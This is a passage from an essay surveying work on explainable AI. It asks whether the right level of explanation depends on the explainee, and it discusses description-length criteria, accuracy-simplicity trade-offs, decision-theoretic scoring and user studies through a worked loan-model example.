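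The explanation can't be longer than this sum. Because the two routes give the same result, applying I_C to the function of the whole network produces the explanation. The explanation therefore takes no more bits to describe than I_C and that function together, and the function takes no more than the parts and their wiring. Since the sum is only an upper limit, a lower sum doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation.

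They calculate the representation cost for a small classifier that turns 64 input features into scores for two animals and two colours. Each learned number costs 8 bits and each box or wire costs 16:

| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Learned numbers | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Several boxes, with the colour part also reading from the animal part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
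| Several boxes, with colour and animal separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

This looks like a way to choose a level, because it balances simpler parts against more wiring. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact bit counts assigned to the parts matter less than which description is shorter, but changing the bit counts can change which one is shorter. If each box or wire took 80 bits, the description with a single large box would take 2,288 bits and the separated version 2,320. The separated version would still be shorter than the tangled one, because it has fewer wires and fewer numbers. But the comparison between one box and several, which is the one about level, depends on the code.

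### When a simpler network gives a simpler explanation

Suppose someone rewrites a network M as a simpler network M′ that behaves in the same way. The rewrite is an improvement if it doesn't raise the total cost:

L_rep(M′) + L_int(M′) ≤ L_rep(M) + L_int(M)

Moving the terms around gives what Gauderis and colleagues call the parsimony criterion:

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

The bits saved on the network must at least equal the extra bits needed to interpret it. This condition follows from the definitions by one line of algebra, so it can't settle anything they leave open. In the classifier, separating colour from animal saves 1,824 − 1,744 = 80 bits and doesn't make the parts harder to interpret, so it meets the condition.

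The person matters more in other cases. Suppose a bank could rewrite its loan software to use capped income, which removes the need for an exception. An analyst at the bank uses capped income every day, but the applicant has never heard of it. With invented numbers, the costs might be:

| | Rule with its exception | Capped income |
|---|---|---|
| Representation cost | 30 | 20 |
| Interpretation cost for the analyst | 6 | 4 |
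| Interpretation cost for the applicant | 6 | 21 |
| Total for the analyst | 36 | 24 |
| Total for the applicant | 36 | 41 |

The rewrite saves 10 bits of representation. It passes easily for the analyst, who needs 2 fewer bits for interpretation, but fails for the applicant, who needs 15 more. The software, the behaviour and the formula are the same in both cases.

Methods for rewriting a network also differ in how much of the original they must preserve, as Gauderis and colleagues show in their comparison. Some must match the network component by component and can miss patterns that span components. Others must match only the network as a whole, so they can find more natural parts, but those parts may not correspond to anything in the original. A rewrite that uses capped income would match the loan software as a whole while replacing its steps, so an auditor who wanted to check the original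 steps might have reason to object.

### Does comonotonic coding remove the person?

Gauderis and colleagues want researchers to be able to minimise the representation cost without measuring anyone's interpretation cost. This is possible under an assumption that they call comonotonic coding. Any code corresponds to a probability distribution in which shorter descriptions are more probable: L_rep(M) = −log₂ P_rep(M). The assumption is that a network with a shorter description is never harder to interpret:

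If P_rep(M) ≤ P_rep(M′), then L_int(M′) ≤ L_int(M).

Every rewrite that shortens the network therefore passes the parsimony criterion. If M′ has a shorter description than M, its probability is higher, so by the assumption its interpretation cost is no higher. The left side of the criterion is then positive and the right side is zero or negative.

The proof is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption. To satisfy it, researchers have to choose a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of network they expect people to understand easily. Gauderis and colleagues suggest networks with few connections, few dimensions or a hierarchical structure. They describe the choice as a prior belief in explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network. Readers who don't want to believe this can treat it as a hope, and if the hope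 is mistaken, the code will only be less efficient. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in their classifier example doesn't satisfy the assumption.

So the assumption encodes a guess about the explainee, which can't be right for everyone if people find different things easy. The analyst finds the capped-income version easier to interpret than the rule with its exception, and the applicant finds it harder. No code can be comonotonic for both of them. A code that makes the capped-income version more probable violates the assumption for the applicant, one that makes the rule with its exception more probable violates it for the analyst, and one that makes them equally probable violates it for both.

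This objection isn't fatal, because people may rank most networks in the same order of difficulty. Nearly everyone probably finds a network with ten connections easier to understand than one with ten thousand. If people do agree on the order, one code could serve a large group, and researchers could choose it before knowing which member of the group would ask. But finding out whether people agree this much would require studying people. In a shorter version of the paper, Gauderis and colleagues suggest that what counts as interpretable may depend on the observer's computational capacity.

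### What a space of descriptions can rule out

Someone who believes in a single right level can reply that these frameworks still rule out many descriptions, whoever is asking. In the loan model, requiring the groups to match the output leaves about one grouping in 565. Intervention tests can then reject rules that give the right verdicts by the wrong steps, if the mappings are simple and hold up on new cases.

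Length can rule out more descriptions. The tangled classifier has a connection it doesn't need, and removing it shortens the description however many bits each connection takes. Adding a condition about a hat to the income-and-debt rule makes the rule longer and makes it cover fewer refusals, so we can reject that condition without asking the applicant anything.

This kind of argument works when one description is at least as good as another in every respect, but the disputed cases involve trade-offs. Leaving out the exception makes the loan rule shorter but wrong about one type of applicant. Using capped income removes the exception but adds a term that some people would have to learn. The frameworks can express these trade-offs exactly, but someone has to decide how much error to allow and how heavily to count a new term against a description.

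## Can a few measurements stand in for the explainee?

Perhaps these decisions don't have to depend on anyone's judgment. A bank could measure how much a mistake would harm the applicant, which terms the applicant knows and which question they are asking, then use a formula to pick the level of explanation. This compromise is appealing because the level would still depend on the explainee, but only through a few facts. Given those facts, it would be no more a matter of opinion than the right strength for a pair of glasses. Two banks with the same measurements would pick the same level, without needing to know anything else about the applicant.

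### Why simpler explanations contain errors

A formula like this is useful only if simplicity and accuracy conflict. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that they do, at least when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao treats an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs and an explanation as another function that approximates it. Any explanation significantly simpler than the system must be wrong about at least one input, because an explanation that was right about every input would be the same function as the system and therefore equally complex.

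The theorem concerns the complexity of the system's behaviour, not the system's size. A billion-parameter network that gave the loan model's 16 verdicts would be no more complex, in this sense, than a one-line rule that gave the same verdicts. The theorem also guarantees only a single error, which might concern just one applicant in a billion.

Rao tries to show that the errors are much larger when the behaviour has no pattern. Suppose a model takes strings of *n* bits as inputs, and a coin toss decided each of its yes-or-no verdicts. Rao claims that, almost certainly, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of verdicts is wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation could list 60% of the verdicts and give the remaining inputs whichever verdict is more common among them. It would be wrong about at most 20% of the inputs, and for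 large *n* it would be barely longer than 60% of the table. Rao's argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, so a model with no pattern has no short explanation that is even roughly right.

Most useful models do have patterns. If the output changes only gradually with the inputs, one can divide the range of each input into intervals and record one output for each combination. With ten intervals per input, a model with two inputs needs 100 records and a model with ten inputs needs 10 billion. This is an upper limit on how long an explanation has to be, and many models need far less. (A model that gives everyone the same score needs one record, which is also a counterexample to the lower limit that Rao proposes for all such models.)

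An explanation can also be simpler because it covers fewer cases. Rao calls an explanation local if it only has to be right near a particular input, and shows that, at any given complexity, the best local explanation is at least as accurate as the best global one. For example, even without its exception, the income-and-debt rule is right about the applicant with income 2 and debt 3 and about all four types of applicant one band away.

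These results describe a trade-off but don't determine which point on it to use. Rao picks a point by setting a maximum complexity, which stands for the reader's cognitive capacity, so a single number represents everything about the reader.

### Putting a price on the loan descriptions

A slightly richer formula can use the reader's stakes as well. Suppose the four descriptions of the loan model take an applicant 0, 2, 4 and 7 units of effort to absorb. These numbers are invented, but the order is plausible. Suppose also that errors matter to the applicant in proportion to a stake, *w*:

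total cost = effort + *w* × share of types the description gets wrong

| Description | Effort | Share wrong | Total at *w* = 8 | Total at *w* = 32 | Total at *w* = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 0 | 7/16 | **3.5** | 14 | 70 |
| Approves income band 3 and above | 2 | 5/16 | 4.5 | 12 | 52 |
| Approves when income band is at least debt band | 4 | 1/16 | 4.5 | **6** | 14 |
| The same rule, with its exception | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | **7** |

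When little is at stake, it isn't worth learning more than "approves everyone". The income-and-debt rule becomes best at a stake of about 10.7, and the version with the exception becomes best at 48. Any stake from 11 to 47 therefore favors the income-and-debt rule, so the bank wouldn't need to measure the stake precisely.

"Approves income band 3 and above" is never the best description, whatever the stake, because it is better than "approves everyone" only if *w* is above 16 and better than the income-and-debt rule only if *w* is below 8. This is true even though no other description is both easier and more accurate. It takes half the effort of the income-and-debt rule but removes only two of the seven errors, while the income-and-debt rule removes six.

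The income rule could still be the best under a different formula. If a reader can absorb at most three units and wants the fewest errors within that limit, as in Rao's approach, the income rule is the right choice. So even perfect measurements of effort and stakes don't determine the level of explanation until someone decides whether to add effort and the harm from errors together or limit one of them.

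The best description also depends on the question. At a stake of 8, "approves everyone" was best, but that changes if only the verdict on the applicant with income 4 and debt 4 matters. The first three descriptions in the table get this verdict wrong, so the totals are 8, 10, 12 and 7, and the full rule with its exception is now best. If only the verdict on the applicant with income 2 and debt 3 matters, the totals are 8, 2, 4 and 7, and the income rule is best, even though it is poor advice for this applicant. A useful question has to cover more than one verdict, and someone has to decide which other cases count.

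The effort of understanding a rule also depends on the explainee's vocabulary, much as interpretation cost varies between people in Gauderis and colleagues' framework. Bank staff who use the term "capped income" every day might need 5 units of effort to understand the full rule instead of 7. At a stake of 32, the full rule then has a total cost of 5 for staff, compared with 6 for the rule without the exception. For applicants the full rule's total is still 7, so the rule without the exception is better for them.

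### A game for two players

Watson and Floridi, in *The Explanation Game*, enter many more facts about the explainee. In their game, Alice wants to know why a model gave a particular output, and Bob, who can query the model as often as he likes, tries to help her. Alice has to supply several things before they start:

- the output she wants to compare with the actual one
- a level of abstraction, meaning the set of variables she wants the explanation to use
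- the actions she is choosing between, and how good or bad each would be in each situation
- the causal hypotheses she is considering, and how likely she thinks each one is

Each round then has four steps:

1. Bob translates the model's inputs into variables at Alice's level. For example, he might group pixels into larger patches, or genes into biological pathways.
2. He queries the model many times and fits a simpler model, such as a list of rules, to the results.
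3. Alice asks Bob what his model would predict if various things were different, and builds her own model from his replies.
4. She updates her beliefs and works out which action is best.

The explanation is scored on accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Accuracy depends on how closely Bob's model matches the original, and simplicity on how closely Alice's model matches Bob's. Relevance is the utility Alice expects from her best action, given what she now believes.

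Watson and Floridi measure an explanation's simplicity by how well Alice can use it to make predictions, not by its length in words or bits. They doubt that simplicity makes sense independently of a mind. Even if it did, they say, calling one explanation simpler would be no use to Alice if she understood the other one better. In one of their examples, Bob explains why a network classified a picture as a cat by writing out the formula for the whole network, which has about a hundred layers with a million parameters each. His explanation is perfectly accurate, but Alice couldn't use it to predict anything, so it would score very badly on simplicity.

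They illustrate relevance with a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy, in a place where the law protects people from discrimination by race but not by wealth. The bank refuses Alice, who is black and poor. It could truthfully cite either her wealth or her race. Taken as a rule, each explanation is wrong about one of the four kinds of applicant, and both are equally simple. But Alice has to decide whether to sue. Suing would gain her 5 if race was the reason and lose her 1 if wealth was. She thinks the two are equally likely, and either explanation would make her 90% sure of the reason it cites:

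| What the bank cites | Expected utility of suing | What Alice does | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her wealth | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4 | Doesn't sue | 0 |
| Her race | 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4 | Sues | 4.4 |

Watson and Floridi conclude that citing Alice's race is better, and that nobody could know this without considering her preferences. They seem right that it's better. But here the bank could just say that it approves anyone who is white or wealthy, which is fully accurate and hardly longer. Relevance matters more for a real credit model, because the bank would have to leave most of the model out of its explanation.

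Their relevance score is also flawed because it rewards good news. Before hearing any explanation, Alice expects a utility of 2 from suing. Suppose a different bank really does consider only wealth, and tells her so. Her expected utility falls from 2 to 0, so the explanation scores worse than no explanation, even though it saved her from a lawsuit with a utility of -1. Harding and colleagues avoid this by defining goodness as the reward in the real situation, which would give the explanation a score of +1.

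### What the game settles

Watson and Floridi compare explanations on each of the three scores separately instead of combining them. One explanation dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the others. The explanations that nothing dominates form a Pareto frontier, and Alice picks whichever of these she likes. The frontier excludes bad explanations, but if we measure simplicity by effort and leave out relevance, it doesn't narrow her choice among the four descriptions of the loan model. All four are on it, even the income rule that was never the cheapest.

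*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute options like these for decision trees. One program quickly searches for trees that do well on both accuracy and explainability, and another checks that no similar tree dominates them. The user has to specify how to measure explainability, and gets a set of trees to choose from.

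Watson and Floridi say that Alice and Bob are almost certain to reach the frontier if three conditions hold:

- The models they fit have a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. Models that could fit any pattern whatsoever might do well on Bob's samples and badly on everything else.
- The available data determine the effect of every change Alice might ask about.
- Alice is rational and updates her beliefs consistently.

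Each round can also be fast, except possibly when Bob chooses variables. If the model has 30 inputs, he has over a billion subsets to choose from. Watson and Floridi think the best way to narrow these down is "irreducibly context-dependent", so they offer no general method.

Alice states her level of abstraction before the game begins, and the guarantee applies to explanations at that level. She can play more rounds at other levels, but Watson and Floridi say that explanations at different levels may not be comparable. The level is therefore mostly an input to the game, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a formula for the right level.

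Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, try to work out the level from Alice's utilities instead. They argue that an existing procedure for learning coarse causal variables from detailed data sometimes merges things that an agent has practical reasons to keep apart, and sometimes does the reverse. Their version of the procedure takes the agent's utilities into account.

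### Measuring what a description leaves out

Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, develop a similar idea into a theory of how people choose causal variables. They first measure how much a cause *C* tells us about an effect *E*, in bits:

CMI(*C*, *E*) = Σ *q*(*c*) × *p*(*e* | do(*c*)) × log₂ [ *p*(*e* | do(*c*)) / *p*(*e*) ]

The sum is over all values *c* of the cause and *e* of the effect. "do(*c*)" means that someone sets the cause to *c*, and *q*(*c*) is the probability that they choose that value. A coarser variable merges some of the values of *C*, and the information it loses is the difference between its CMI and that of *C*.

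In the loan model, an applicant's exact type carries 0.99 bits of information about the verdict. Knowing only whether income is below debt loses 0.29 of those bits, because of the exception, and knowing only whether income is in band 3 or above loses 0.88. Knowing only whether debt is above capped income loses none.

Lost information may not matter to the person who loses it, so Kinney and Lombrozo also calculate its value. The value of observing something is how much better someone's best choice turns out, on average, when they can observe it first. The value of lost information is how much that value falls when they can observe only the coarser variable. If the bank leaves out the exception, someone who plans to pay off debt loses information but no value, while someone who plans to borrow up to debt band 4 loses both.

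If someone's only goal is to give accurate probabilities for the effect, and they score themselves by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the value of lost information equals the amount lost. So measuring information in bits isn't quite as neutral as it looks, because it gives the right answer for someone who only wants to predict the outcome.

### Six experiments on compression

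Kinney and Lombrozo predicted that people prefer compressed descriptions unless the compression loses information they value. They tested this in six online experiments with more than 2,300 people in total.

In the first, 450 people read about made-up insects, mushrooms or rocks. In the insect version, 70% of larvae developed blue wings in a warm, dry tank, compared with 1% in cold tanks. In a warm, humid tank, 70%, 85% or 98% did, depending on the group. Participants rated how good it would be to include certain claims in a summary, such as "raising larvae in a warm tank causes blue wings" and the same claim about a warm, humid tank.

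| Blue wings in a warm, humid tank | Information lost by ignoring humidity | Claim with the higher average rating | People who strictly preferred the shorter claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 bits | Shorter | 36% |
| 85% | 0.01 bits | No significant difference | 21% |
| 98% | 0.06 bits | More detailed | 10% |

The averages fit the theory, but the preference for brevity was weak. Even when humidity made no difference, almost two-thirds of people didn't strictly prefer the claim that left it out. The second experiment found much the same pattern when 483 people rated the shorter claim before seeing the others. The third, with 458 people, tested whether participants were favouring whichever cause raised the probability of the effect most, but information loss predicted their ratings better.

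The fourth experiment is the most relevant to the compromise, because it kept the data the same and changed the decision. In one version, participants imagined choosing headache medicines for a pharmacy. Type-1 Reptol helped 85% or 98% of patients, Type-2 Reptol helped 70%, and another ingredient helped 1%. Some participants had to stock any medicine that helped at least 50% of patients, so the type of Reptol didn't matter. They rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the same claim about Type-1 Reptol. Others had a threshold of 80%, which only Type-1 met, and they clearly preferred the claim about Type-1. Kinney and Lombrozo excluded 408 people who failed comprehension checks, more than the 372 they analysed, but they report broadly similar patterns when they include everyone.

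People might have been following rules of polite conversation, because they were rating summaries for a colleague. So in the fifth experiment, 400 people wrote down what they themselves had learned. They were more likely to distinguish the two types when the difference affected which medicines they would stock.

In the sixth experiment, 202 people playing a role-playing game could buy one of two note cards about healing remedies. One cost 100 coins and contained only the fact that mushrooms were stronger than flowers. The other ranked all five remedies and cost either 100 or 120 coins. A large majority bought the ranking when the prices were equal, but many bought the shorter card when the ranking cost more, especially if the mushrooms were all about equally strong. Another version of the experiment also found an effect of price, but no significant effect of the value of the information that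 the shorter card left out.

These results suggest that stakes and effort influence how much detail people want, roughly as in the formula for the loan descriptions. But the experimenters knew the stakes because they had assigned them, which a bank can't do with its applicants' plans. The ratings were also of general claims about causes, whereas the refusal of one person's loan is a single event, and Kinney and Lombrozo think that explanations of single events may follow different norms. They mention work by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, who found that people prefer concrete details when explaining a single event, even if the details don't help to predict it.

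### What a bank could find out in advance

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a reason to think that the stakes alone can't determine the level. Suppose an ideal decision-maker sees a model's inputs and its prediction, and knows how these relate statistically to the outcome. An explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction can't contain anything this person couldn't work out, so it can't improve their decisions, no matter how much is at stake. Explanations help real people because people miss some of the information in the inputs, so to choose a level for someone, we need to know what they would miss.

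Guo and colleagues separate three quantities, which researchers can learn at different times:

| Quantity | What it measures | When researchers can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | The most that anyone could gain by using the inputs well | Before studying any users |
| Human-complementary value | How much of that gain people's own decisions fail to capture | After watching people decide without the explanation |
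| Behavioral value | How much the explanation changes people's results | After people have used it |

In an example about whether to do a biopsy, the theoretic value was about a quarter of what the ideal decision-maker could achieve with no information about the patient. This suggests that there is room for explanations to help, but the figure is the same for every explanation, so it can't be used to choose between levels. Guo and colleagues can also calculate in advance how much an ideal reader who sees nothing else would learn from each explanation. In the same example, this reader learned more from seeing a similar past patient than from two common methods that score how much each input mattered. But they warn that the ranking may not match what helps people in practice. They also cite an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, in which adding explanations didn't significantly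 improve the decisions.

The bank would have similar trouble with the loan formula. It can count each description's errors without meeting any applicants, and it could ask applicants what they want to know and give them a short vocabulary test. The stakes are harder to measure, because applicants may not have decided what to do next. Harding and colleagues suggest a stand-in for cases like this, but it represents listeners in general rather than the particular applicant.

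Effort is probably the hardest to measure beforehand. Watson and Floridi score simplicity by how well Alice can predict Bob's model, which nobody can know until Bob has explained something to her. The bank could use scores from earlier applicants, but it would then be choosing a level for a group. Explaining also changes the effort needed, because an applicant who learns about capped income from one letter will find the next letter easier.

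Watson and Floridi consider the objection that they demand too much of Alice. They reply that she can start with vague answers and refine them over successive rounds, and that "Alice" could be a team of people with software. This is sensible advice for designing explanations, and rough answers may well be good enough, since the same description is best across a wide range of stakes. But Alice would then discover some of the facts about herself through the explanations, so not all of them would be available for choosing the first one.

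### Which side the compromise favours

Watson and Floridi call their position "relationalism, not relativism". They say that once all the inputs are specified, explanations are straightforward to score and compare, so they aren't all equally good. They are right, as long as everyone accepts their scoring method. But an objective score can still depend on the explainee, just as an optician's prescription is objective but depends on the patient's eyes.

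Someone who thinks the right level of explanation doesn't depend on who is asking could reply that the formula is the same for everybody and only the inputs differ. Woodward and Ross's test seems to support this, because the dependence on context disappears once the context is made explicit. The reply works well when people ask different questions. It may also work when their stakes differ, since an applicant could ask for an explanation that is right about at least 15 of the 16 types.

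It works less well for vocabulary. If an applicant and a bank employee asked the same question with the same stake of 32, the formula would still give the applicant the rule without its exception and the employee the full rule. Counting this as a difference in the question, as one could with the two applicants' plans, would again come close to saying that the level depends on the person.

The compromise mostly amounts to accepting that the level depends on who is asking. Still, a few numbers might capture everything about a reader that affects the level, which would be very useful to a bank that has to write to strangers. This idea would be false if two applicants with the same question, stakes and vocabulary still did better with different explanations, and we can't learn from a formula whether such applicants exist.

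## Do people in fact need different levels?

To find out whether such applicants exist, researchers would have to give explanations at several levels to people who know different amounts, then see who does best with which. Suppose a bank taught applicants and its own staff the income-and-debt rule, with or without its exception, and asked them to predict the model's verdicts on all 16 types of applicant. Here are two invented results, as average numbers of correct predictions:

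| Possible result | Applicants, no exception | Applicants, with exception | Staff, no exception | Staff, with exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| B | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

Staff did better than applicants in both results, but only result A suggests that the two groups need different levels, because the exception confuses applicants and helps staff. In result B, the full rule is better for everyone. To show that experts and novices need different levels, a study has to vary both expertise and level and find an interaction, meaning that the effect of the level depends on who receives it. Even an interaction may not be enough. If the exception helped applicants a little and staff a lot, there would be an interaction, but the full rule would still be best for both.

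The answer also depends on whether researchers ask people which explanation they prefer, ask how well they think they understand it, or test what they can do with it. An applicant might like the bank's short letter, feel sure they understand it, and then borrow more money, which leads the bank to refuse them again.

### Experiments on the amount of detail

In 2013, Todd Kulesza and colleagues explained a music recommender to 17 people in four ways. The explanations varied in soundness (how truthful they were) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). People understood the recommender best when their explanation was high in both, and completeness seemed to matter more. Oversimplified explanations took more mental effort to understand and made people lose trust. But only about four people received each version.

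In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published much larger experiments, with about 3,800 people. Participants guessed the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment, and some could see how the model weighted those features. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes about unusual apartments, perhaps because they had too much to take in. This is good evidence that the right amount of information depends on what people have to do, but the experiments didn't compare experts with novices, so they don't show that it also depends on who is asking.

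Later results are mixed. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 99 people received explanations that kept irrelevant details, merged them, removed them, or combined merging and removal. Accuracy differed between the groups, but only just significantly (p = 0.049, so differences this large would occur about 5% of the time if the level had no effect). Answer times differed more clearly, and confidence didn't differ significantly. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people who received a lot of information did no better than those who received little. It also cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that user studies often disagree about whether explanations help.

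*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many of these conflicts arise because the studies' participants differ in how much they know. That would fit the view that people need different levels of explanation, but it is hard to check because most studies only ask participants to rate their own knowledge.

### Liking an explanation and being able to use it

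The three measures often give different results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which each of 189 people received explanations they could act on, "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but don't help, or none. The people with actionable explanations made the smallest errors and improved most between practice and testing. Yet the three groups were about equally satisfied with the practice session, so measuring only that satisfaction would have missed the benefit.

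People can even trust a system more while performing worse with it. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 28 health professionals varying amounts of explanation from a system for diagnosing breast cancer. When the system displayed high confidence scores, the professionals trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, found that people with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations, though for different reasons. A bank that chose explanations by asking either group which ones they trusted might therefore send everyone numbers.

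*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, gives another reason for caution. It reports that people given counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would reverse the decision, understood their explanations less well than people given explanations based on the applicant's features. The EU Court of Justice suggested that information about such changes might be enough for people like CK, the woman refused a phone contract. However, the study's participants were making decisions with an AI's help, so they were more like loan officers than applicants.

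How much detail people want in an explanation may not depend much on what they already know. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) surveyed 58 people and found no relationship between how well they knew an app and how much detail they wanted in explanations of it. This is weak evidence against tailoring explanations to users, since people who want the same amount of detail may still perform best with different amounts.

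### Experts and novices

Explanations seem to affect experts and novices differently. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) compared people's reactions to a classifier of handwritten digits, using familiar digits and digits from an unfamiliar script. Each explanation showed similar examples, and people judged its helpfulness quite differently for the two kinds of digit. However, the study varied what people knew and did not vary the level of the explanation.

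According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues found that explanations of an AI's advice improved the performance of less experienced clinicians most and didn't significantly help experts. The study compared giving an explanation with giving none, so it doesn't show that experts would have done better with a different explanation.

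In a few studies, researchers varied both the explanation and the expertise of the people who received it:

- *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes several kinds of support for decisions about managing diabetes. With textual explanations, people who knew little about diabetes management made 69.4% of decisions correctly and those who knew more made 72.5%. With another kind of support, the figures were 71.8% and 77.9%. Both groups did slightly better with the second kind, as in result B above.
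- *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a test in which ten novices and ten experts worked through three explanations of a model, either one at a time or all together. It measured usability and satisfaction.
- *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) compares a standard AI assistant with one that adapted its replies to the user's expertise. Users found the adapted assistant more helpful (3.08 against 2.84) but harder to understand (3.46 against 3.61). Experts thought it suited their expertise better, while non-experts thought the standard one suited theirs better.

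None of these is the experiment the dispute needs:

| Study | What varied in the explanation | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Engaging with AI* | Kind of decision support | Correct decisions | Groups as small as eight people |
| *Explaining AI Without Code* | Order of presentation | Usability and satisfaction | Five people per combination |
| *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* | Standard or adapted replies | Ratings | Adapted replies were also longer |
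| Gaube and colleagues | Explanation or none | Diagnostic performance and ratings | No comparison of levels |

The replies meant for non-experts may still have contained advanced terms. If so, non-experts who preferred the standard assistant were rejecting a failed attempt to simplify rather than a simpler level of explanation, and the apparent interaction between expertise and level may only reflect that failure.

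Small studies that find no difference are weak evidence that people don't need different levels. For example, *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports that 18 students' experience with language models didn't significantly predict how well they understood some explanations of a language model. The correlation was 0.30, which could matter in practice, but a sample of 18 is too small to reliably distinguish a correlation of that size from chance.

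### Explanations that language models adapt

Language models make it easy to write a separate explanation for each audience, and several recent systems do this. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, August 2026) introduced XstrAI, which explains predictions of diabetes and stroke. For every audience, XstrAI starts with the same scores for how far each feature of the patient pushed the prediction up or down. One language model then plans an explanation for a patient, a clinician or a data scientist, another writes it and a third checks it.

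The versions differ in content and order as well as tone. The patient's version leaves out the exact values and moves features the patient could change, such as body mass index, up the list by 0.62 places on average, while these features hardly move in the clinician's version.

Musicco and colleagues asked 15 people, five from each audience, to rate six accounts each. Lay people stood in for patients:

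| Average rating out of 5 | Patients | Data scientists | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Useful | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Increased trust | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

These ratings are respectable, but each person saw only the accounts written for their own group. The clinicians might have liked the patients' version just as much. The study also didn't test comprehension, so the ratings reflect only what people believed they understood. Musicco and colleagues describe the human study as preliminary.

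There was an interaction between version and audience, but it appeared in rankings by language models acting as judges. The judges ranked the patient's version far above average for patients and far below average for data scientists. This shows that the versions are recognisably different and that language models rank them as suited to different people. Evidence that data scientists themselves did worse with the patient's version would be more persuasive.

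The patient's version may also have lost some accuracy. An automatic check found the correct direction of effect for 70% of features in the patient's version, compared with 100% in the other two. Some of the shortfall may come from vague wording rather than mistakes, but a patient needs to know whether a feature raised or lowered their predicted risk.

People don't always recognise the audience that a language model is writing for. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes a study in which participants guessed whether explanations of task plans were for AI experts, domain experts or non-experts. In an agricultural example, they identified 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23.3% of those for non-experts, worse than random guessing. Ratings of understanding nevertheless tended to rise after the system adapted an explanation.

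Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *ELI-Why*, using ordinary "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters matched the answers to the intended level only half the time, compared with 79% for answers the researchers had collected from the web. Newer models may well do better.

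In a second experiment, people with different levels of education said whether an answer contained a concept new to them and, if so, whether it connected to something they already knew. An answer counted as informative only if both were true. If nothing was new, they got a more advanced answer, and if the new concept didn't connect, they got a simpler one. Among people with a graduate education in physics, GPT-4's graduate-level answers were informative for just 19% of questions.

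This comes closer than the XstrAI study to testing whether people need different levels, because the same person could receive several levels. But Joshi and colleagues partly built the conclusion into their measure. They count an answer as informative only if it contains something new, so people who know more will tend to need more advanced answers. A good explanation can also connect facts that someone already knows. In the loan case, an applicant might know both of their bands and still not realise that the model compares them.

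### Better understanding or just more satisfaction?

Some research on adapting to expertise measures only satisfaction. *ExPerT* (2026) reports that 16 people were more satisfied with a language model's replies when the model was given their level of expertise, whether they had stated it or software had estimated it, partly from their typing. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) finds a link between underestimating users' expertise and dissatisfaction in conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. But GPT-4 estimated both the expertise and the satisfaction, and the data can't show that the underestimation caused the dissatisfaction.

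In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) also tested comprehension. Fifty people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical research. For three other pieces of research, they asked a chatbot at least three questions and then read a summary it wrote for them. The average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.21 to 1.39. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. People also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about.

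In this study, adaptation came with both better understanding and more satisfaction. But users' ratings of the summaries had almost no correlation with their comprehension, so a developer who kept whichever version users rated highest could easily choose one that they understood less well.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the summaries helped because they were personal. Everyone read the experts' summaries first, and the chatbot's differed in length and style. The gains didn't vary significantly with education, health literacy, familiarity with the topic, age or sex, though with 50 people only a large difference would have shown up. The chatbot may have written summaries that were better for everyone. Giving each reader a summary written for somebody else would help separate the two possibilities, but neither Chan and colleagues nor Musicco and colleagues did this.

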